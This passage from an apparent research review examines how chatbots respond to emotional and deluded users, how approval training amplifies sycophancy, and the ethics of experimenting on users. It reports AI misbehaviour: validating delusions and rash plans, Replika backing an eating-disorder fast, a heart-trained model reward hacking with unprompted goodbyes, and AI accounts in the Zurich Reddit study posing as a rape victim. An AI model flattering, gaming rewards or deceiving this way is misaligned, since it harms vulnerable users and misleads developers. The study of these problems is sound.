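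Two other papers address different questions, so they don't provide further confirmation. *Technological folie à deux*, which introduced the related term "bidirectional belief amplification", tested the idea only with simulated users. *DelusionEval* (2026) took conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals and had newer models write the next replies. The newer models still showed behaviours typical of such spirals, but no user was there to react to them.

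### How common is severe harm?

The 19 logs can't be used to estimate how often long conversations with chatbots lead to harm. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. Nobody knows how many people have had equally long conversations without coming to harm.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer, with an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025. It found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Augustin and colleagues say severe cases amount to the AI confirming delusions. *Who's in Charge?* also found signs that distortion had actually occurred in 0.048% of conversations. According to the paper, other cases may have left no trace.

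Anthropic's earlier study could not have detected rates this low. At a rate of 0.076%, about 100 of its 131,484 emotional conversations would be severe cases. Such cases are more common in conversations about personal matters, but even ten times as many would barely affect the average. Anthropic also chose not to examine the reinforcement of delusions or extreme patterns of use. Its finding that most conversations change little is therefore compatible with the accounts of the 19 users and is no evidence against them.

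A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. The 19 users had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each, so a few people in trouble can account for many of the severe cases in a sample.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania (cited in Augustin et al.), which would be more than half a million people if 800 million people use it each week. This is an estimate of how many users may need a careful reply. It doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some users would have these conditions even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health.

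### Beliefs and feelings

Reinforcing a belief is different from strengthening a feeling, although one often leads to the other. Suppose the furious employee begins to suspect that the colleague is plotting to get them fired, and an assistant agrees. The employee may well become angrier, but they might instead become calmer because they no longer doubt their own judgement. An assistant that calls the theft outrageous could also increase the employee's anger without changing any belief, since the colleague really did take the work.

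The anger and the belief in a plot can also last different lengths of time. The anger may be gone by morning, but the belief may remain and bring it back whenever the colleague walks past. A study that measured only how the employee felt at the end of the chat would miss this.

The labels that Mehta and colleagues used can't show changes in feeling. A message counts as endorsing a delusion if the writer seems to believe something impossible or highly implausible, whether the message is calm or terrified. The researchers note that the labels don't measure how firmly users held a belief or how distressed they were. Augustin and colleagues likewise distinguish delusions associated with AI from "affective destabilization", in which the user's emotions become unstable.

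Some harmful episodes seem to consist mainly of a feeling. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes users who become absorbed in a chatbot project that seems hugely important to them. They are elated and neglect food, sleep and other people, but they don't necessarily hold clearly delusional beliefs. A search for delusional messages could miss these users. Anthropic's measure of sentiment could do worse, because it would count their growing elation as an improvement.

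## How models respond to emotion, and what training for approval does

Researchers can test how a user's emotion affects a model's replies by writing the user's messages themselves, varying only the emotion, and comparing the replies. Logs don't allow this comparison because they don't include the reply a calmer user with the same problem would have received. Such tests cost little and put no one at risk, but they measure only the model's replies, not their effect on users, because a scripted user has no feelings to amplify.

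### The same facts with and without distress

Upset people tend to write more messages, so a model that treats them differently might be reacting to the length of the conversation rather than to their emotions. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*. They scripted three users with rash plans. The first wanted to quit an office job to write full time, with a side income of about $75 a month and six months' savings. The second wanted to borrow money to expand an online shop that had made a profit in one month out of three. The third wanted to move abroad without a job or a visa plan.

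Each user gave the facts in one of three ways:

- in a single unemotional message;
- over several unemotional messages;
- over the same number of messages, with added expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation.

The user then announced the decision, asked "Good choice, right?" and, after the model's answer, demanded to hear that it would be fine. Each of six commercial models went through every version six times, for a total of 324 conversations. A separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six, scored how strongly the replies endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100, without being shown which version the user had followed.

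Endorsement averaged 12.2 after a single message, 18.6 after several neutral ones and 31.5 after several distressed ones. Distress added 12.9 points, or about half a standard deviation. Spreading the facts over several messages added 6.4 points, which was not statistically significant, though length may still have a smaller effect.

| Model | Neutral user | Distressed user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
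| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

Only Claude Opus showed no significant change. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, so paying for a company's best model did not guarantee steadier advice. The main result held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored every conversation, with a difference of 13.9 points.

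Some of the increase may reflect kindness rather than worse advice. Four of the score's eight items cover warnings about risk, and the other four cover encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone. Each item is worth up to 12.5 points. A model that gave a desperate user the same warnings in a gentler tone would therefore score higher, and a large enough change in tone could account for most of the 12.9-point increase.

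The distressed users also gave the models new reasons. One said of writing, "If I don't grab onto this, I really don't think I can hold on." A sensible friend who heard that might think leaving the job was more reasonable than before, but still not reasonable on $75 a month.

We also don't know how the endorsement would affect a real user's feelings. Hearing that the plan is good might both relieve their desperation and increase their excitement.

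### Simulated users on companion apps

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with simulated users who replied to its messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine characters with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the outlook of an "incel", a man who resents women because he can't find a partner. A clinical psychologist reviewed the characters. Each one made small talk with Replika before raising risky subjects, such as a plan to skip meals. A program checked the simulated users' messages and had them rewritten if they were out of character.

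An emotion classifier labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies across 1,674 exchanges as curious and 20.7% as caring. Anger, annoyance and disgust each appeared in fewer than 1%. GPT-5 sorted the replies by strategy and classed 90.9% as supportive or mirroring. This category includes any reply that affirms or echoes the user, so the figure doesn't measure how often Replika mirrored users' emotions.

Replika's calm support could still be dangerous. When a character with an eating disorder felt guilty about eating and planned to fast for a day, Replika replied, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." Chi and colleagues found the same mix of mild tone and agreement in replies to angry Reddit posts. A test for heated language alone would miss both cases.

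GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. The rate was 26.6% for characters with eating disorders. When characters of any kind said they intended to do something dangerous, GPT-5 judged 71.8% of the supportive replies harmful. When the test was repeated on Character.ai, the overall rate was 35.7%. Juneja and Lomidze designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

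The exact percentages are also uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250 exchanges, but if about 15% of replies are harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time.

None of Replika's replies in the scenarios written specifically about anxiety counted as harmful, and Juneja and Lomidze suggest Replika handles such disclosures more safely. This may overstate its safety, because if repeated reassurance feeds anxiety in the long run, as *Situating Vulnerability* proposes, a judge could approve every reply and still miss the harm.

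The simulated users can't show whether Replika calmed anyone, because the checking program kept them in character. An anxious character would stay anxious even after a reply that would have calmed a real person.

### When training strengthens agreement

Training on approval could explain why models agree too readily with upset users. If the people who rate replies favour those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes agreement more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.)

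They analyse an idealised version of training, in which the probability of each possible reply changes according to a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than the other replies the original model might write. When β is small, this simply means that agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than the others.

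Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 30% of its replies, and the reward model gives each of those replies one point more than a correction. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of every agreeing reply by about 2.7, which raises agreement to 54%. With β = 2, agreement rises to 76%. A model that never agreed before training would not start to, because this kind of training only changes how often the model gives replies it might already have given.

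When training pushes hard, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing replies score lower on average.

The result applies to any measurable feature of a reply, including whether it shares the user's anger. We can't tell from the mathematics whether real reward models give higher scores to replies that share it.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a user's false claims. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

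They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With more candidates, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the rest. On most of these questions, selecting for reward should have made the model more willing to correct the user, so training on preferences doesn't have to make a model sycophantic.

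A reward model can favour agreement or correction even when most ratings go the other way. The standard model depends on the average strength of raters' preferences, measured in log-odds. Suppose raters slightly prefer agreement, by 55% to 45%, in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, so the reward model favours correction. A small number of raters who firmly reject flattery could therefore do a lot to reduce it, if developers collect their judgements on the right examples.

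Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training on people's ratings of replies to their own messages will make models more sycophantic than training on independent raters' judgments, because people often hold the mistaken belief they are asking about. The employee whose colleague took the credit would be in this position when giving a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### How much raters favour agreement

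People have a fairly weak preference for agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large datasets of human choices between replies. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries.

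Raters often favoured agreement when the user was right, as they should. Results were less consistent for claims about other people's conduct, the kind an angry user makes. When such a claim was wrong, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points.

Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, so its large gap somewhat supports the worry about users' own ratings. But the platforms also differ in their users, questions and instructions, and some of these categories may contain only a little over 100 comparisons.

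Companies can also have a language model grade replies, and its scoring guide can introduce a bias that no human rater had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them.

They then trained a small Llama model on scoring guides that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the guide emphasised the value and 36.9% when the guide suppressed it. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant scoring guide can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens at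 AI companies.

An assistant can also become more agreeable without further training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore agree with them more than it would in a test on a fresh account.

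### Training for warmth

If users approve of warm replies, training on approval will probably make a model warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested how warmth affects accuracy. The researchers had 3,667 replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the results. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

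The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without personal remarks. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These did about as well as the original models or better, so training itself didn't cause the warm models' worse performance. The warm models still did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test.

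These figures come from a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The preprint's abstract lists increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average increase for any of the four question sets (4.9 to 8.6).

The rewritten replies were supposed to differ only in style, yet the models' answers changed in substance. A developer who only wants a friendlier tone may therefore get more agreement too, as Kirk and colleagues also found when they steered a model towards friendliness. A model that endorses false beliefs is a risk for a sad user who believes that everyone at work hates them. But the researchers measured wrong answers to factual questions, often with a sentence about the user's mood added, and didn't measure how the warm replies affected anyone's mood.

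### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training on approval going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew. According to OpenAI, the updated model fuelled anger and urged users towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update could have affected many people within a few days.

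OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a copy of the announcement on its community forum). It later said, more specifically, that the changes, including the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

A new signal can do this even if it is usually sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward scored corrections one point higher than agreement, while thumbs ratings score agreement 1.5 points higher than corrections. If the developer gives each signal a weight of one half, agreement scores a quarter of a point higher overall. By the rule that Shapira and colleagues analysed, training would then increase agreement where it used to reduce it. OpenAI has not published the real numbers.

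The warning signs before the launch were weak. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's offline tests did not detect the problem and that testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, though some thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and the company went ahead. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI as admitting that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

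Users liked a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, which is good evidence that short-term approval is an unreliable guide to whether a model is good for people. It is weaker evidence about anger, because the A/B results covered all kinds of conversations and can't show that angry users liked having their anger fuelled. OpenAI's account also describes only the model's replies, with no measurements of how angry users were afterwards.

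### Training on hearts

Meta has published a much more detailed account of training on approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, with the same weight on helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts.

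| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. This increase came with a considerable loss of helpfulness, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

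The goodbyes are a clear example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what the developers wanted. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends in a friendly way, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version wished them well and said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

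Training on hearts also made the model more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks. The training increased hearts most in emotional conversations (role-play, relationship support and casual companionship).

We would not expect this if training for approval simply taught models to mirror users' emotions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. Both the standard reply and the one the reward model preferred are sympathetic but not gloomy. The standard reply asks what happened, while the preferred reply says that tough times are temporary, offers a list of resources and does not end with a question.

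In the simple loop, training of this kind seems to make every reply more cheerful, whatever the user feels, instead of raising *g*. The added cheerfulness brings the assistant's tone closer to that of a user who is thrilled about a business idea, but further from that of the furious employee. Whether it soothes or enrages the employee is a separate question.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points larger on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot will give more hearts and also come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts retains users. They report A/B results for hearts but not for how many users returned.

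### Training for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project that set out directly to increase engagement. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people engaged and 19.4% in how much they engaged, counting only those who engaged at all.

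The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models that predicted users' behaviour, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

One reason, as with hearts, was that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common. Users also rarely reward a clarifying question, even if it leads to the answer they wanted, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Finally, the predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. This last bias is especially problematic for a study of emotion, because a reply could get a high score just for following a happy message.

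Meta didn't give up on user behaviour altogether. The team still used predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation to help select examples for training.

Optimizing too hard for the main reward also backfired. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, according to the reward model, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team then began treating win rates above 65% as a warning.

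A small experiment in the same project suggests that mirroring can grow even when nobody rewards it. The researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model saw them, so emojis could not affect the reward. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The experiment tested only emojis, but if emotional tone behaves the same way, a model could copy a user's anger or its own earlier outrage even when training doesn't reward it.

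### From engagement to amplification

The argument that training for approval or engagement amplifies emotion has four steps: people respond well to replies that match their feelings, the reward model learns this, training makes such replies more common, and those replies leave users feeling more strongly.

The middle step of this argument is well supported. Meta's reward model for hearts learned which features users reward, including the goodbyes, and training made those features more common. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts.

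There is much better evidence that users prefer agreement and cheerfulness than that they prefer shared anger. None of these projects compared how users rate angry and calm replies to the same angry message. The closest evidence is the large preference in Chatbot Arena for replies that agree with mistaken moral claims, but a reply can agree that a colleague is a villain without sounding angry.

The final step, that the model's replies amplify the user's feelings, is mostly conjecture. In the best experiment on anger, Li and Shih's participants instead ended up less angry when the chatbot validated and mirrored their anger before offering another view of the event. Agreement does seem to affect people in other ways. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models on long-term well-being, cites an experiment in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic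 models made people less willing to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. But these are changes in intentions and reliance, not emotion, and a person can become more dependent on an assistant that calms them.

A company that wants to keep its users might do best by calming them, because someone who opens an app furious and closes it relieved has a good reason to return the next time they are angry. So what the company trains the model to maximise could matter a great deal. Rewarding replies that get another message from the user may favour provocation, as in the manipulative goodbyes, while rewarding use a month later may favour replies that bring relief.

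High retention wouldn't prove that an assistant is good for its users' feelings, because one that soothes the same worry every evening may keep a user longer than one that helps them get over it.

The case for calming is also weaker for pleasant feelings. A user who is thrilled about a business idea doesn't want an assistant to calm them down, and users gave hearts to cheerful, encouraging messages. If training on approval does amplify an emotion, it is more likely to amplify excitement than anger.

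### What developers could train and test for instead

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. The company would ask these users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. It would use the answers to evaluate the model and, if the measures prove sound, to train it too.

One example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer each time, and a rater who sees only one message will probably approve of it. Only a question asked later could reveal that weeks of such answers had kept the user from facing the facts.

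It is hard to tell which of hundreds of replies affected a later rating. Suppose one version of an assistant leaves users 2 points angrier the next day than another does, on a scale where people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20. A company would need about 1,600 people per version to detect this difference reliably, which is easy with millions of users. But one person's rating would provide almost no information about the effect of a single reply.

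Anderson and colleagues suggest two cheaper substitutes for measuring how people fare later. A company could reward features that a judge can recognise in one reply, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, once researchers have shown that these features predict later outcomes. It could also train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the first part of a conversation. Both would be open to the same kind of gaming as hearts.

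Critics could object that follow-up surveys are intrusive, or that an assistant should not decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues answer that the surveys should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They also say users should be able to choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks with them and one that challenges them, and be free to overrule it. This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well, but a furious person may be especially unlikely to choose the assistant that challenges them.

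Training for well-being wouldn't always mean reducing bad feelings, either. Anderson and colleagues define well-being as how someone's life goes over time rather than their mood in the moment. If the employee's anger lasts long enough for them to raise the theft with their manager, they may be better off than if an assistant had soothed them into letting it go.

Developers could instead limit mirroring directly. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user stops training from increasing agreement, while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. In the earlier example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 30%. The penalty applies only where the user is mistaken, and developers need a reliable way to detect agreement.

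Emotions make this harder, because anger at a real theft isn't a mistake. A developer would have to decide how much shared anger is too much, and Li and Shih's results are a reason not to set the limit at zero. Changing the reward may not be enough if models copy tone the way they copied emojis. Nie and colleagues also had to clean up the earlier messages in their training conversations.

Tests before release are the easiest of these changes to make. Shin and colleagues want companies to check routinely whether a model's advice changes when the user is distressed, and Anderson and colleagues propose rerunning the same scenarios after every major update. Either check might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released without testing specifically for it. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a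 test can show whether a chatbot's replies encourage users to depend on it instead of other people, but a trial with real users is needed to show whether they do.

So far, laws have regulated disclosure more than training. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

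## The ethics of experimenting on people's emotions

To find out whether an assistant makes angry people angrier, researchers have to give some angry people replies that might have that effect. In its feed experiment, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts by users' friends for a week. The dispute over the experiment was about whether those users had agreed to take part and who had reviewed the plan.

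### What Facebook's users had agreed to

Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in two sentences. They wrote that a program had classified the posts, so no researcher saw any text, and that the work was therefore consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy. Every user accepts this policy when opening an account, and the researchers treated that as informed consent.

This reasoning covers privacy but not the experiment itself. Someone who lets a company analyse their posts hasn't agreed to let it hide their friends' good news to test their reaction. The policy may not even have covered the analysis. Robinson Meyer (2014) reports in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* that the version in force in January 2012 did not include the word "research", which Facebook added that May.

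Hancock and his graduate student Guillory were at Cornell University at the time. Cornell, like other American universities, has an institutional review board that vets research on human subjects, but the board decided that the project fell outside its programme. Cornell said that Facebook had run the experiment before Hancock began working on the results, so he was not directly engaged in research on people. This is hard to reconcile with the published paper, which lists all three researchers as having designed the research. Kramer later wrote that he had designed the experiment himself.

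Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, told *The Atlantic* that she was concerned until the researchers said their local review board had approved it. She later said they had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". Facebook said it had a strong internal review process but gave few details. Apparently nobody outside the company had weighed the risk to users before the experiment began.

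In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases under the Common Rule, the US rules on research with human subjects. The journal's policy is to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data, and the rule did not stop the researchers from using the data. Verma defended the decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

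Cornell's decision and the Common Rule together leave a gap that lets a company run an experiment without consent and then give the results to university researchers, who would have needed a review board's permission to run it themselves.

Kramer apologised in a public Facebook post for "the way the paper described the research and any anxiety it caused", as Lorenzetti reported in *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions* (2014). He conceded that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety. He also wrote that the team had never meant to upset anyone and that the effect on people was the smallest that could be detected statistically. The small effect is a weak defence, because the researchers learned its size only by running the experiment.

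### The arguments for and against

The critics' argument doesn't depend on how much harm the experiment did:

1. Facebook altered what people saw in order to find out whether this would change their emotions.
2. Researchers who do this need people's informed consent. If asking first would spoil the study, they should at least explain it afterwards and let people withdraw their data.
3. Facebook's users had none of these protections.
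4. The experiment therefore wronged them, even if it made nobody noticeably sadder.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, argued that users did not give informed consent to Facebook's emotion experiment by accepting its data policy. He added that Facebook labels its adverts but gave users no sign that it had altered their feeds for research. The American Psychological Association's code requires psychologists to explain any deception by the end of data collection, but the paper reporting the experiment mentions no such explanation. The public heard about the experiment more than two years after it took place, and nobody could tell from the paper whether Facebook had altered their own feed.

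Defenders mainly dispute the second premise. Michelle Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, restate an argument that Michelle Meyer had made in 2015. Applied to Facebook, it goes like this:

1. Facebook already chooses which posts people see, and changes how it chooses without asking them.
2. Nobody knew whether a feed with fewer emotional posts would be better or worse for users.
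3. If Facebook could acceptably give either feed to everyone without consent, it could acceptably give each feed to some people. Everyone would get an acceptable feed, and nobody would have less say than before.
4. The experiment was therefore no worse than an untested change, and it had the advantage of producing knowledge.

The argument's weak point is the "if" in its third premise. Users might accept a feed that leaves out posts they would find dull, but many would surely object to one that deliberately hid their friends' good news. In *All the world's a laboratory?*, Puschmann and Bozdag also reply that a practice isn't right just because companies do it constantly. Someone could, without contradiction, demand consent for both the experiment and untested changes. Michelle Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before imposing an untested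 policy.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Michelle Meyer and colleagues suspected that public anger at such tests partly reflects a dislike of experiments, whatever they compare. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The director either printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, put up posters, or ran an experiment comparing the two.

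On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, participants rated the badges 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74. The researchers also read participants' explanations in four of the studies. About 18% of those who judged an experiment complained that the people affected had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy made this complaint, although the descriptions didn't mention consent in either case.

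Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation, that people object to an experiment when they object to either of the policies it tests. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert containing only one of these ingredients will draw objections from 30%, but 60% will object to an experiment that serves one dessert or the other at random, even if none of them minds experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the scenarios, comparing the experiment with each person's less-favoured policy. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less-favoured policy, so the aversion disappeared. However, each participant had rated only one option, so the researchers had to estimate how the same person would have rated both policies.

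Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, avoided this problem by having 1,955 people each rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below even their less-favoured policy. About 24% objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy. 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, but 37% ranked it as the best.

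The wording of a study may strongly affect whether it finds experiment aversion. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found the aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but found no general aversion in six studies with altered descriptions and questions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. Some measures in the altered studies still showed the aversion, and the longer descriptions may have made participants less attentive.

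Heck's result is good evidence that some people object to an experiment even when they accept everything in it, but it doesn't show that Facebook's critics were making this mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people objected to what Facebook did to its users, and a person could reasonably object to hiding happy posts without being prejudiced against experiments.

### When companies compare chatbots

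AI companies also test different versions of their products on users. OpenAI ran A/B tests of its sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it, and Meta ran week-long tests of its AI characters. Both companies later published some of the results, which helps researchers but comes too late for users to refuse to take part. A general notice that a company tests its products wouldn't help users much either, because the furious employee still wouldn't know that today's assistant expresses more indignation than usual.

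Tests on social media set a discouraging precedent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users in these tests don't give consent, rarely know they are being tested and have no protection as research subjects. Verma's point about Facebook also applies to an AI company that tests its own product with its own money, because the Common Rule doesn't require it to seek outside review. Any internal reviewers would work for the company that wants the results.

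University researchers can still use this gap. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* tested adverts about COVID-19 vaccines without users' consent. A Texas review board accepted this because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only aggregate statistics. That seems reasonable for adverts, but if a company tested a chatbot that echoed users' anger, the same arrangement would protect their data without protecting them from emotional harm.

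Michelle Meyer's argument works fairly well for ordinary comparisons of chatbots. OpenAI exposed far more people to the sycophantic model by releasing it than by testing it, so anyone troubled by the test should be more troubled by the release. But the argument depends on the test producing useful knowledge. A company that measures only whether users like a model, not how they feel, exposes them to the risk without learning about the harm. The argument also doesn't justify designing one version to upset people, because nobody would accept releasing that version to everyone.

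### The Zurich experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent in 2024 and 2025. They were studying persuasion, not emotion. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes posting AI-written comments under 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

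In the two most successful conditions, people said that 17% to 18% of the comments had changed their view, compared with about 3% of ordinary users' comments. These figures exclude more than half of the posts because they had since been deleted.

According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, and said they had checked every comment for harm.

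But people who ask for arguments haven't asked for invented experiences. A false claim to have survived rape can make an argument more persuasive than it should be. The researchers also didn't ask the moderators first, though the moderators said they were happy to help researchers who did. OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method can't show how unsuspecting people respond in a live discussion.

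The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports a weaker account from the university, in which the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

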